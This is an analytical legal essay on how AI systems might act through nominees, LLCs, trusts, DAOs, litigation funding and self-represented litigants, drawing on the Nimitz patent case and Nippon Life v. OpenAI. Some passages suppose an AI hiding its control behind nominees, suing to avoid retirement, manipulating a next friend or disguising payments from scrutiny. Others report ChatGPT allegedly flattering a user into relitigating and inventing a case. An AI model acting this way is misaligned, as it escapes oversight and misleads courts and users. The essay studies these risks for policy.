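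The human could also be a nominee, someone named on a company's papers in place of the person in charge. LoPucki cites experiments by the political scientist J.C. Sharman and colleagues, who sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms in 181 countries that set up companies. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. In an earlier test, Sharman obtained a Nevada corporation with a nominee director and nominee shareholders. Sharman also opened an account for it at one of the five largest American banks, using a scan of a driving licence with an old address.

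Those tests are more than a decade old, and Sharman could scan a licence as proof of identity, whereas an AI system would have to borrow a person's identity or forge one. But nominees are an established commercial service, so they are easier to find than a founder willing to endow a piece of software and give up control.

In a trust, a trustee holds legal title to property for someone else's benefit. An AI system can't be the trustee, and it can't be the beneficiary, because a beneficiary has rights that a court can enforce. But many American states allow trusts for a purpose, such as looking after a pet, and a trust to keep an AI project running might qualify. The trustee would own the project's servers and money and would have to follow the trust's terms, which could include consulting the AI system.

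A foundation or nonprofit corporation offers something similar without a beneficiary. LoPucki points out that a nonprofit can have no shareholders or members and be run by a board that chooses its own successors. Companies without owners are therefore quite ordinary, but Bayern's proposal is unusual because it also removes the board.

Terminal of Truths, a chatbot built by the New Zealander Andy Ayrey, shows why someone might want a legal entity to hold property for an AI system. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and its posts later helped to popularise a cryptocurrency called GOAT, which strangers sent to its wallet. Ayrey has spoken of a nonprofit to look after its assets. The people running the nonprofit would have no ownership stake in it, and the chatbot would own nothing. The chatbot's influence would depend on the nonprofit's rules and on whether its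 directors followed them.

Blockchain organisations look like a better fit because their rules already give code a role. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that votes on decisions and holds its funds through programs on a shared digital ledger. According to Reyes (2021), several American states were considering changing their business law to accommodate businesses run by code. Wyoming's 2021 law lets a DAO register as an LLC if its founding document identifies it as a DAO, and the state's ordinary LLC law covers whatever the DAO law does not (Dilendorf Law Firm, *Forming and Operating a Wyoming DAO LLC*, 2021). The Marshall Islands adopted a similar law in 2022. In 2024 Wyoming added a nonprofit form, which requires at least 100 members.

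These laws give legal form to the group, not to its software. According to Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a clinic there has explored whether an AI system could be a DAO's managing member or hold its own membership interest. A member of an LLC has to be a legal person, so the system would probably need a company, such as one from Bayern's pairs, to hold the interest for it. In practice, an AI system may not need to be a member. Many DAOs count votes by digital token, and a program with the key to a wallet can vote the tokens in it, while the other members see only the wallet's address.

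The structures differ in who answers for them:

| Structure | Who signs | Whom a claimant sues | Who can shut it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memberless or paired LLCs | An agent hired or authorised on the software's decision | The company; also the designer, for the designer's own negligence | The state or a court |
| LLC with a passive human manager | The manager | The company; also the manager, for the manager's own wrongs | The members, the state or a court |
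| Trust for an AI project | The trustee | The trustee | A court, or the trust's creator if the terms allow |
| Foundation or nonprofit | Its directors or officers | The organisation | The directors, the state or a court |
| Wyoming DAO LLC | Members or people they authorise; code can move funds on the ledger | The company, through its agent in Wyoming | The members, the state or a court |
| Marshall Islands DAO LLC | Members or people they authorise; code can move funds on the ledger | The company, through its agent in the Marshall Islands | The members, the registrar or a court |

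The designer's liability is the issue founders are most likely to overlook. An LLC protects its members from the company's debts, but Bayern stresses that it doesn't protect anyone from claims over their own wrongdoing. Someone who releases dangerous software inside a company and then resigns can still be negligent for releasing it.

A court can also have trouble enforcing a judgment. An order to hand over money works on a trustee because a trustee who refuses may go to prison. A software-run company with its funds in bitcoin has nobody to imprison, so the court would have to find the machine that holds the keys and seize them. Bayern thinks judges probably have the power to order the seizure.

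### What an ownership register would show

Operating agreements are private. Under the uniform act, the document a founder files with the state lists little more than the company's name, its address and an agent who accepts legal papers. Bayern observes that an outsider would have to discover an unusual arrangement before challenging it, and that the people behind it could rewrite the agreement once someone did. They could also lie and name a member who has no role.

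The obvious remedy is a beneficial ownership law, which requires companies to identify the humans who ultimately own or control them. Congress passed one, the Corporate Transparency Act, in January 2021. LoPucki had thought in 2018 that the United States was unlikely to do so, and cited an estimate that gave an earlier bill a 1% chance. From 2024 the Act required most small companies to report to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, every individual who owned at least a quarter of the company or substantially controlled it. Only law enforcement and certain other authorised users could see the reports.

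A year of lawsuits repeatedly suspended and revived the requirement, and in March 2025 the Treasury issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state still had to report, and they could leave out American owners. Under that rule, someone who forms a pair of LLCs in Wyoming does not have to file a report with FinCEN, so LoPucki was close to right about the result despite being wrong about Congress. The rule left the act in place, so the Treasury could restore the requirement without new legislation.

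Even the original requirement was a poor fit for Bayern's company. Companies had to name individuals, and FinCEN assumed that every company would have at least one individual in substantial control. A memberless company might have had nobody it could truthfully name. It would still have had a reason to name someone, because a blank entry would have attracted attention.

Britain is stricter and requires every company to have at least one human director. Since November 2025, new directors have also had to verify their identity. A subsidiary generally can't be a member of its parent, which rules out Bayern's pair of companies that own each other. A public register lists the people who hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, or who otherwise control it. A company may lawfully declare that it has no such person, but it must still name its human director.

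European Union countries also keep registers of beneficial owners. If a company cannot identify a beneficial owner, it reports its senior managers instead, so the register still names a human. The general public lost its right to consult these registers in November 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice held that open access violated privacy. Authorities and banks can still use them, as can people with a legitimate interest, including journalists who investigate money laundering.

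These registers record who has the power to decide, whether or not that person uses it, so they would not reveal a passive manager. A woman who owns all of a company and approves whatever its software proposes is its beneficial owner by any definition, and an entry naming her would be accurate.

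## Who may bring a lawsuit, and who may stand behind the plaintiff

The woman who approves whatever her software proposes can also take the software's disputes to court by having her company sue. A judge ordinarily has no more reason than a registrar to ask who made the decision. The software can't sue in its own name, but a proxy can get around some of the obstacles much more easily than others.

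A plaintiff in an American federal court must meet three requirements. *Capacity* is the power to take part in a lawsuit, which Rule 17 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure recognises in individuals, corporations and other bodies that the law allows to sue. *Standing*, which comes from Article III of the Constitution, requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The *real party in interest* is the person who holds the right being enforced, and Rule 17 requires the suit to be in that person's name. Lawyers also speak of "statutory standing", which depends on whether the statute behind the claim allows this kind of plaintiff to sue.

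An AI system lacks the capacity to sue because it is neither an individual nor an organisation, and it can't be the real party in interest because it holds no rights. Standing is less clear-cut. The law treats the wrongful deletion of a system as damage to its owner's property, but the Constitution does not expressly require the injured party to be human, and one federal appeals court has accepted that a monkey can suffer an injury.

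### Suing for someone who cannot

A four-year-old hurt in a car crash has a right to compensation but no legal capacity to sue for it. An adult can sue for her as her "next friend", but the child is still the plaintiff, and any money is hers. A next friend makes up for the plaintiff's lack of capacity but can't give the plaintiff a new right, which is largely why the lawsuits on behalf of animals failed.

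In 2011 Naruto, a crested macaque on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, took pictures of himself with a photographer's unattended camera. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued the photographer, David Slater, in 2015 as Naruto's next friend, alleging that Naruto was the author, owned the copyright and had suffered economic harm. According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that these allegations were enough to give Naruto standing under Article III, whether or not PETA was a proper next friend. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2018) explains that a 2004 decision of the same court, *Cetacean Community v. Bush*, bound the judges to accept that animals can have constitutional standing.

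Naruto still lost, because the Copyright Act does not authorise animals to sue. PETA also failed as next friend, because it had no significant relationship with Naruto and because Congress has authorised next friends only for prisoners challenging their detention and for "minor or incompetent persons", as Duane Morris' *Ninth Circuit Recently Slams PETA Over Monkey Selfie Lawsuit* (2018) reports. The judges were annoyed that PETA had settled with Slater and then tried to stop the appeal before they could rule. They wrote that it seemed to be using Naruto as "an unwitting pawn in its ideological goals". Courthouse News reports that a third judge, N. Randy Smith, would have ended the case at the next-friend question without asking whether a monkey can have standing.

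The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, tried a different route in New York, petitioning for habeas corpus on behalf of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. Habeas corpus is a court order that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. New York lets someone else petition on a prisoner's behalf, so the choice of proxy was less of a problem than for PETA. In June 2022 the state's highest court rejected the petition by five votes to two. It wrote that habeas corpus protects "human beings who are unlawfully restrained, not nonhuman animals" (quoted in Tauber, 2022). The majority also reasoned that animals cannot bear legal duties.

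The Nonhuman Rights Project called the two dissents a tremendous victory, but other courts have not followed them. Hawaii's intermediate appeals court rejected a similar elephant petition in a six-page opinion in January 2026. The law blog inversecondemnation (2026) thought the petition needed almost no discussion, and noted that the same argument had failed in Colorado.

*Naruto* is slightly more promising of the two for an AI system. A lawyer would still have to describe an injury to the system itself, persuade a court to extend a precedent about whales to software, and find a statute that lets software sue. Banner Witcoff (2018), an intellectual property firm, suggested that lawyers could also cite the decision to argue that nobody has statutory standing to sue over the copying of AI-created works. But the decision implies that, at least in the Ninth Circuit, Congress could let AI systems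 sue in federal court by saying so plainly.

Finding a suitable next friend would also be difficult. The developer has the closest relationship with the system, but it would be the defendant in a suit over its plan to switch the system off. That leaves a devoted user, such as the founder of UFAIR. A judge would then have the same concern as in PETA's case, that the next friend was using the plaintiff as a pawn, since nobody could easily tell whether the system's stated wishes came from the user's prompting. The system could also manipulate its next friend, which was never a worry with the macaque.

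Habeas corpus, the route tried for Happy the elephant, suits AI systems less well. It moves a body out of a place of confinement, but an AI system can run as thousands of copies in several data centres. A judge who wanted to free the system would have to decide which copies to move and where.

### Claims that already belong to someone

A proxy can avoid all this by suing over a right that a human or a company already has. Suppose the state agency adopts its stricter limits on diesel generators, and the cold-storage company must replace three of its machines. That cost is an injury, the rule caused it, and a court can remedy it by striking the rule down. Standing depends on who was hurt, so the company has standing and doesn't have to show whose idea the lawsuit was. This is true whether its manager wanted the lawsuit, approved it without reading it, or unknowingly signed papers that an AI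 system had added for its own purposes.

Suing through someone else would suit some of an AI system's aims better than others. A system that wanted to challenge a rule on generators could choose from many plaintiffs, because the rule hurts many companies. A system that wanted to avoid retirement would struggle, because its best plaintiff might be a subscriber who had paid for access, and a court would probably award that subscriber a refund rather than order the company to keep the system running.

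The plaintiff does not have to be the person who was hurt, because the owner of a legal claim can often assign, or transfer, it to someone else. The leading case is *Sprint v. APCC* (2008). Long-distance telephone companies owed payphone operators small sums for calls made from payphones. About 1,400 operators assigned their claims to collection firms, which sued in their own names, charged a fee and promised to hand over everything they recovered. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the firms had standing, since they held legal title to the claims and a win would remedy the operators' injuries. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, thought a plaintiff who keeps nothing has no real stake in winning.

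An AI system cannot receive an assignment of a legal claim because it can't own one, but a nominee can, and so can a company whose operating agreement requires it to follow software's output. Under *Sprint*, a nominee does not lack standing merely because it would pass on all the winnings. However, most states forbid the assignment of personal-injury claims, for example, and a company can appear in federal court only through a lawyer.

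The third route is to pay for somebody else's lawsuit. In third-party litigation funding, an investor covers a litigant's costs in return for a share of any settlement or judgment. The funder is not a party, so it needs no capacity, standing or right of its own. An AI system could pay a plaintiff's lawyers from a cryptocurrency wallet, but the law would treat whoever runs the system as the funder.

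### The patent owners who had never met their lawyers

Colm Connolly, then chief judge of the federal district court in Delaware, uncovered an arrangement that combined assignment, funding and nominees. The arrangement didn't involve AI, but it is the best available evidence of how a hidden decision-maker can litigate through people who don't know what they are signing.

In April 2022 Judge Connolly issued two standing orders for the cases before him. One required litigants to disclose certain outside funding. RPX's *Heightened Disclosure Requirements Hit Cases Newly Assigned to Judge Connolly* (2022) quotes the other, which required companies such as LLCs to name every owner, "proceeding up the chain of ownership" to the last individual or corporation. According to Above the Law (2022), the judge was apparently concerned that a funding deal might affect a plaintiff's standing.

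By September the judge suspected that several LLCs suing over patents had not complied, and he ordered their owners to come to court. His 102-page opinion, *Nimitz Technologies LLC v. CNET Media, Inc* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, includes the transcript of their testimony. Mark Hall was the sole owner of Nimitz, which had filed 11 suits in Delaware over a patent on video streaming. He did not know the patent's name or what it covered. He had paid nothing for it, and said he knew he owned it "because I have the paperwork that says I'm the owner". Hau Bui, who ran a food truck and a restaurant, owned Mellaconic, which filed 44 suits in nine federal districts. A friend had offered him the chance to "make passive income". He could not name one of the law firms representing his company, though that firm's lawyer was sitting about 20 feet away.

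The friend was the office manager of IP Edge, a Texas firm that makes money from patents. IP Edge and its affiliate Mavexar created the LLCs, arranged for them to receive patents, found the lawyers and decided when to sue and settle. Hall believed that Nimitz kept 10% of the proceeds, and Bui's share was 5%. The LLCs owed the costs if a case went badly.

On November 10, 2022, Connolly ordered the companies to produce their communications with IP Edge and Mavexar about how the companies were formed, hired lawyers and settled cases. He also demanded bank statements, documents about the companies' addresses (Nimitz's office was a FedEx drop box) and sworn lists of assets. Nimitz asked the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, to block the order. The appeals court paused the order, then refused to block it in December. Nimitz had still not complied the following April, when the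 district court ordered the company's lawyer to explain why he should not face sanctions. Nimitz produced the documents two days later.

They included an e-mail in which an IP Edge employee told the lawyer "We bought the patents" and named Nimitz as the plaintiff. Nimitz did not exist yet, and IP Edge filed the papers to create it within hours. The seller, an investment fund owned by the French government, was still entitled to 35% of the revenue. The lawyer had filed all 11 Delaware cases and settled seven before he had any contact with Hall.

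Connolly concluded that IP Edge was the "de facto owner" of the patents because it controlled and profited from the lawsuits. He referred the lawyers to their disciplinary authorities, three IP Edge lawyers to the Texas committee on unauthorised legal practice, and the whole matter to the Justice Department and the patent office. He left the investigating to them and expressed no opinion on whether anyone had committed a crime in the patent filings.

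### If the firm had been an AI system

The same questions would quickly expose a passive human owner whose instructions came from software. Hall was exposed by his ignorance, and would have been whoever was directing him. If an AI system had been directing him, his e-mails would have led to its account, and its logs might have been more complete than the documents the LLCs handed over, which were missing attachments.

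Going further would be harder if an AI system were involved. When Connolly asked Bui why anyone would give him patents for nothing, Bui told him to ask Mavexar, which had partners and an office manager whom a court could identify. With an AI system, the next person to question would be whoever ran the system's account, and that person might know as little as Bui did. The account's records might show whether that person had asked for patent lawsuits or the system had come up with the idea, which is the difference between nominal human control and AI-initiated action. The ownership papers and bank statements would not show this.

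Money was also central to Connolly's reasoning. IP Edge took at least 90% of the profits while the owners did nothing, an arrangement that is hard to explain innocently. An AI system whose goal was a particular ruling could let its nominee keep all the winnings, and the accounts would look normal. It could also spend an afternoon teaching the nominee what the patent covered, although IP Edge's preparation calls before the hearing evidently had little success.

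The number of cases suggests that this sort of litigation can go on for a long time before anyone looks into the plaintiff. Mellaconic filed its first Delaware suit in September 2020 and had settled all but two of its 19 cases there by the time Connolly called his hearing two years later. Settlements usually end a case before a judge has any reason to question who the plaintiff is.

A lawyer's ordinary duties are probably a better safeguard than a judge's suspicion, because they apply in every case. Under the professional rules that Connolly cited, the client decides whether to settle, and a lawyer paid by someone else needs the client's informed consent. A lawyer who follows those rules has to talk to the human owner and not just the owner's "consultant", which the lawyers in *Nimitz* didn't do.

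Connolly's insistence on live testimony also helps. In July 2024 the Federal Circuit upheld his contempt finding against the sole officer of another patent company, Backertop, who had repeatedly failed to appear. The court considered in-person attendance critical to the investigation, according to IPWatchdog's *CAFC Affirms Contempt Finding Following Violation of Judge Connolly’s Standing Orders* (2024). Someone who would sign a form for $25 on RentAHuman might refuse if it could mean flying to Delaware to be questioned by a federal judge.

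### The dispute over funding disclosure

Connolly's orders cover only his own cases, and no national rule requires litigants to reveal who is paying for their lawsuits. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, which proposes changes to federal court procedure, has had such a rule on its agenda for more than a decade. It formed a subcommittee in October 2024, after more than 120 companies urged it to act, according to Mondaq's *Advisory Committee Advances Litigation Funding Review*. Law360's *Judiciary Panel Backs Legal Finance Project, Subpoena Rules* reports that the committee agreed in April 2026 to keep working on disclosure obligations. When it met again on October 21, it had no draft and had not decided which rule to amend. One member, Magistrate Judge Annie Christoff, was "still not sure that a rule is feasible or necessary", Law360's *6th Circ.'s Sutton Floats Class Action Limits At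 Judiciary Panel* reports. The committee will return to the subject in April 2027.

In a May report, the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules (2026) recommended a narrower rule, under which companies in federal lawsuits would disclose any parent business and any publicly held business that directly or indirectly owns at least 10% of them. The rule is meant to help judges identify their own financial conflicts. It would not have required Nimitz to disclose IP Edge, which was neither publicly held nor, on paper, Nimitz's parent. At a January hearing, witnesses asked the committee to extend the rule to litigation funders, but its members showed little interest, according to Law360's *Judiciary Panel Gets Earful On Legal Financing, Subpoenas*.

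Congress was considering at least five funding bills by May 2026. The committee's October 2025 minutes mention two in the House, the Litigation Transparency Act and the Protecting Our Courts from Foreign Manipulation Act. None of the bills had become law by that meeting. Senator Chuck Grassley released another in February 2026, for class actions and mass injury claims. In April, the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that hears many patent disputes, proposed its own disclosure rule.

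The states have moved faster, and Legal Newsline's *Proposed rule seeks spotlight on funders of patent cases* lists eight with laws on litigation funding, including Wisconsin and Georgia. North Carolina enacted a statute in 2026, and a California law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Some of these laws restrict foreign money or funders' control over a case instead of requiring disclosure. The federal district courts for New Jersey and the Northern District of California also have disclosure rules, the latter for class actions. Britain, Germany and China have adopted nothing similar, according to Mondaq's *Trends In Third-Party Litigation Funding*.

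The main proposal before the committee comes from business groups. Lawyers for Civil Justice and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform's *A Revised Proposal* (2026) would require litigants to disclose the existence of funding and the funding contract. Supporters argue that a defendant should know who can veto a settlement, and that a judge can't spot a conflict of interest with an undisclosed investor. They also point out that litigants must already disclose their insurance. *Nimitz* is strong evidence for them, since both the defendants and the judge were misled about whom they were dealing with.

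Funders reply that they help people of modest means sue large companies, and that judges can already order disclosure when it matters. National Law Review's *An Empirical Analysis of Litigation Funding in the Federal Courts*, which opposes the business groups' proposal, examined 163 rulings on requests for disclosure. Judges refused 89 and granted 74 at least in part, but they made a litigant hand its funding contract to the other side in only 19, and never merely because funding existed. These rulings show that judges are selective, but not how often funders control cases, because a defendant has to suspect a funder before asking about one. Weld (2026), in *IP Rights Group Urges Against Litigation Funding Disclosure*, reports a more practical objection from an inventors' group, that disclosure would put independent inventors at a disadvantage against large companies.

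Even a strong disclosure rule would mostly miss AI systems. Supporters want to identify outsiders who have a financial stake in a case and can influence decisions in it, but an AI system could make all the decisions without having a stake. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), Connolly's funding order is unusual in also covering funders who want "a non-monetary result", which would include an AI system that funded a case to set a precedent. But if a system drafts the papers almost for free and the plaintiff pays the filing fee, there is no funder to disclose. A rule aimed at AI would have to require litigants to disclose who makes the decisions, and they would object that this exposes their private discussions with their lawyers. The committee has already run into that problem with human funders.

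### Reports of an AI agent suing a human

In early 2026, it briefly seemed that an AI agent might try to sue without a human proxy. *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?* reports that traders on Polymarket, a betting site, saw about a 45% chance that an agent from the social network Moltbook would sue a human by February 28. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* (2026) recounts, with some scepticism, that screenshots of agents threatening to sue people also circulated.

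The threats and bets were not lawsuits. The threats may not have come from agents, since humans write some of Moltbook's posts. Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify which ones, and he was able to edit any post on the site. The betting price is even weaker evidence, because anyone who had bet that a lawsuit would be filed had a reason to file one in an agent's name. A human would then have done the filing, and the court would have had no plaintiff with capacity to sue.

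Real lawsuits involving AI have ordinary plaintiffs. Stephen Thaler sued in his own name to have an AI system legally recognised as an inventor. The plaintiff in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* is an insurance company.

The closest thing to an AI agent filing a claim is a commercial service in England. JustClaim (2026) announced in May that AI agents "can now file UK small-claims cases" through its software. The agent gathers the facts about a debt of up to £100,000 and prepares the claim. JustClaim then sends the user a link to review, sign and pay, and files the papers with the county court. The user is the claimant and has to sign every document, but presumably doesn't have to read them.

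## Court filings written by AI for people without lawyers

JustClaim's customers already know that somebody owes them money, but a general chatbot such as ChatGPT can enter a dispute much earlier. When a user describes a bad experience, the chatbot may say that someone has wronged the user and broken a particular law, then draft a complaint. It can also draft the next paper each time the court or the opponent responds. The user signs everything and the claim is the user's own, so the rules that stop an AI system from suing in its own name don't prevent this.

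This route suits individuals, who may conduct a federal case without a lawyer. No one then has a duty to ask these self-represented (pro se) litigants what they want, and the judge may be the first person to read the filings closely.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

On March 4, 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in the federal district court for the Northern District of Illinois. Its complaint (Nippon Life, 2026) is the fullest account of the facts, but it gives one side's version.

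Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance with Nippon through her employer. Nippon stopped her benefits in 2021, she sued, and they settled on January 2, 2024. Nippon paid her, she gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, which meant she could not bring it again. A year later she wrote to her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the settlement because it might rest on errors and omissions. He replied that she couldn't. Dela Torre uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted. ChatGPT allegedly answered that she was, and she fired her lawyers.

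She then described the settlement to ChatGPT and asked how to get out of it. ChatGPT suggested Rule 60(b), which lets a federal court undo a final judgment on grounds such as misconduct or new evidence. It also drafted a motion arguing that her own lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. She filed the motion on January 22, 2025. The judge denied it three weeks later, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had begun a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it.

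Published counts of Dela Torre's filings differ. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) gives over 60 and a subpoena, while *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives at least 44. Nippon's complaint lists her filings but gives no total. In the first case, after the motion to reopen, she filed 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and one subpoena. In the second, she filed 44 motions and similar papers, and 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. One paper is on both lists for the second case, so the total is 87, excluding the motion to reopen and the complaints.

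Nippon attributes all of the papers to ChatGPT. The subpoena demanded surveillance records within five days, in a case that had been closed for a year. Another paper cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a decision that doesn't exist, and when Nippon's side asked ChatGPT about it, ChatGPT produced a summary. Some of the papers still had the scales-of-justice icon that ChatGPT puts beside its headings, which suggests that Dela Torre pasted in its output with little editing.

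Even by Nippon's account, though, the aim was hers. She told her lawyer on January 3, 2025 that she wanted to reopen the case, and she consulted ChatGPT only after he replied on January 7. ChatGPT allegedly reassured her, gave her a legal theory and helped her continue litigating. She was therefore directing its use, though her control over individual filings may have been nominal. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged, and that ChatGPT encouraged her to litigate for that reason. The complaint contains little evidence of this, and the motive would in any case be OpenAI's rather than the chatbot's.

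Nippon makes three claims:

- **Interference with a contract:** OpenAI, through ChatGPT, knowingly induced Dela Torre to break the settlement.
- **Abuse of process:** she used court papers to harass Nippon, and OpenAI helped her.
- **Unlicensed practice of law:** ChatGPT gave legal advice and drafted legal papers without a licence.

It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

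OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the company's argument that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that the judge in her cases should decide whether her arguments were appropriate. It added that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge and intent that the lawsuit's first two claims require.

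Kalish thinks OpenAI is being inconsistent, since it also praises ChatGPT as a tool that advances access to justice. But the two positions are compatible, because a tool can help litigants without knowing anything, as books of legal forms have long done.

Nippon's better answer is that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT. It argues that a manufacturer is responsible for its product, that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitors them. Nippon also cites Gervais and Nay's work on intention in AI agents, and OpenAI's description of the agents that broke into Hugging Face as "hyperfocused" on a goal. OpenAI replies that persistence is not enough and that the question is whether the AI "desired" the outcome. The monitoring allegation seems the weakest part of Nippon's answer unless someone at OpenAI learned of this settlement,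 because software that scans chats for misuse would not ordinarily alert anyone to an insurance contract.

The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, when Kalish's article appeared, and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

### How many people are doing this

Two studies of federal court records suggest that many more people are suing without lawyers, and that AI is helping them write their complaints. Neither study shows how many of these people would have sued without AI.

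*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. Self-represented cases made up about 11% of filings until 2022, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The annual number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 to 41,490. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court, rather than defendants, who do not. It was concentrated in fields where people already often sued without a lawyer, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and was almost absent from complex fields such as patents.

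Shah and Levy then used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check 1,600 complaints for AI-written text, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms seem to be rare. It flagged 1% of complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, although Kalish describes the 18% as a share of self-represented filings. The sample also under-represents people without lawyers, so their true rate could well be higher.

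Press reports have also misstated the figures on the courts' workload. *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure* (Brown, 2026) reports a 158% increase in the volume of court filings. Shah and Levy actually counted docket entries, which include judges' orders and scheduling notices as well as the parties' papers, during the first 180 days of self-represented cases. In the second quarter of 2025, the latest they could measure, the number per court was 158% above its earlier average. The average increase since late 2022 was 64%. Much of the 158% reflects the larger number of cases, since entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. Entries also rose by 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers, so people without lawyers are not the only source of the increase.

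People who sue without a lawyer do not seem to be doing any better than before. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found that judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards. They also found that plaintiffs and defendants without lawyers still won outright less than 1% of the time.

*The New Pro Se*, a 2026 University of Miami study by Cohen-Sasson, compared complaints filed within the AI period. It flagged complaints as probably AI-drafted using three features of style: even sentence lengths, words that chatbots favour and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints written without a court form, the flagged ones cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per thousand words against 4.4 for the others. Even so, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended, compared with 53.6% of the others, and more of the flagged cases ended before the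 defendant answered. The flagged plaintiffs also won less often, but so few cases reached a judgment that this difference could be chance.

These results don't show that AI makes a given case weaker, because many recent cases are still open and quick dismissals are overrepresented among those that have finished. Cohen-Sasson suggests that easier drafting brings in weaker cases, and that chatbots tend to agree with users who overrate their claims. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, he describes the loss of two filters on weak cases: the effort of writing a complaint and a lawyer's warning. Dela Torre received a lawyer's warning but rejected it after consulting a chatbot.

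Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts objects that people also end up in court more often in hard economic times. He told Law360 Pulse that self-represented federal filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession, and that consumer debt and defaults have been rising again. A recession is unlikely to explain all of the recent increase, which was about 50% in the two years from 2023 to 2025. But Tashea is right about his main point, that nobody has shown how many of these lawsuits would not exist without AI. Shah and Levy do not claim to have identified a causal effect.

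The evidence that AI systems initiate lawsuits is even weaker. A text detector can indicate whether AI wrote a complaint, but not whose idea it was to sue. Cohen-Sasson found that 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others. This difference could arise because chatbots talk people into suing, or because they help people who had wanted to sue for years but couldn't afford to.

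### The case for allowing it

Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations after four universities rejected his son. None would take on a racial discrimination case. According to Law360 Pulse, he and his son used AI to write their complaints and recently defeated part of a motion to dismiss one of them. Zhong speaks English as a second language and has no legal training.

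The strongest argument for not restricting chatbots is that people like the Zhongs usually wouldn't be able to sue without one. That makes it somewhat unfair to judge a chatbot's complaint against a good lawyer's. Cohen-Sasson also points out that if more people sue and the success rate stays the same, more people succeed. Shah and Levy's figures give this some support, since settlements within 180 days of filing rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of those plaintiffs presumably got something worth having, though the records don't show the terms.

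People who use AI can also lose a good case. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer, told Law360 Pulse about an opponent who filed five or six very long complaints, apparently with AI, until the court dismissed her case. He thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer. The people AI helps may also not be the poorest. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% as filings surged.

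AI-written filings also hold up everyone else waiting for a judge. In Law360 Pulse's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a Washington state judge, Wilson, says that litigants who used to file one or two motions "can file 10 motions in 20 minutes". Some courts have responded by offering their own help. The Alaska courts worked with a legal technology company on a chatbot for people without lawyers (Pierga, 2026, *GPT, Esquire*). A court's chatbot could at least direct people to the right form, and the court would control its answers.

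### The duty that comes with a signature

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers, and litigants without one, to sign every paper they file. The signature certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the signer believes the paper has no improper purpose, its legal arguments are not frivolous, and its factual claims have or are likely to have evidence behind them. Someone who signs a chatbot's draft without reading it has made no inquiry, so the rule as written already prohibits nominal human control of a filing.

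A judge rarely knows how much of a filing the signer read, and the usual clue has been invented cases. In September 2026 Judge Nina Wang, in Colorado, struck out a self-represented serviceman's objections because several citations looked like AI inventions, and refused to let him file a corrected version. The National Law Review's *When the Robot Lies* reports that he also misdescribed some real cases. Other courts have fined self-represented litigants $10,000 in Missouri and $2,900 in Michigan, according to Pierga. In January 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, reminded litigants that "accuracy and honesty matter" but declined to punish a plaintiff suspected of citing invented cases.

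People without lawyers also account for much of the problematic use of AI in courts abroad. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* reports 295 Australian cases in which a court or tribunal found such use, 81% of them involving self-represented litigants.

All these sanctions punish mistakes, so courts will catch fewer unread papers as chatbots make fewer mistakes. Judge Wilson has already seen a document that cited real law and described it accurately, though none of that law was relevant to the case. If a paper were both accurate and relevant, a judge would have no reason to ask whether anyone had read it.

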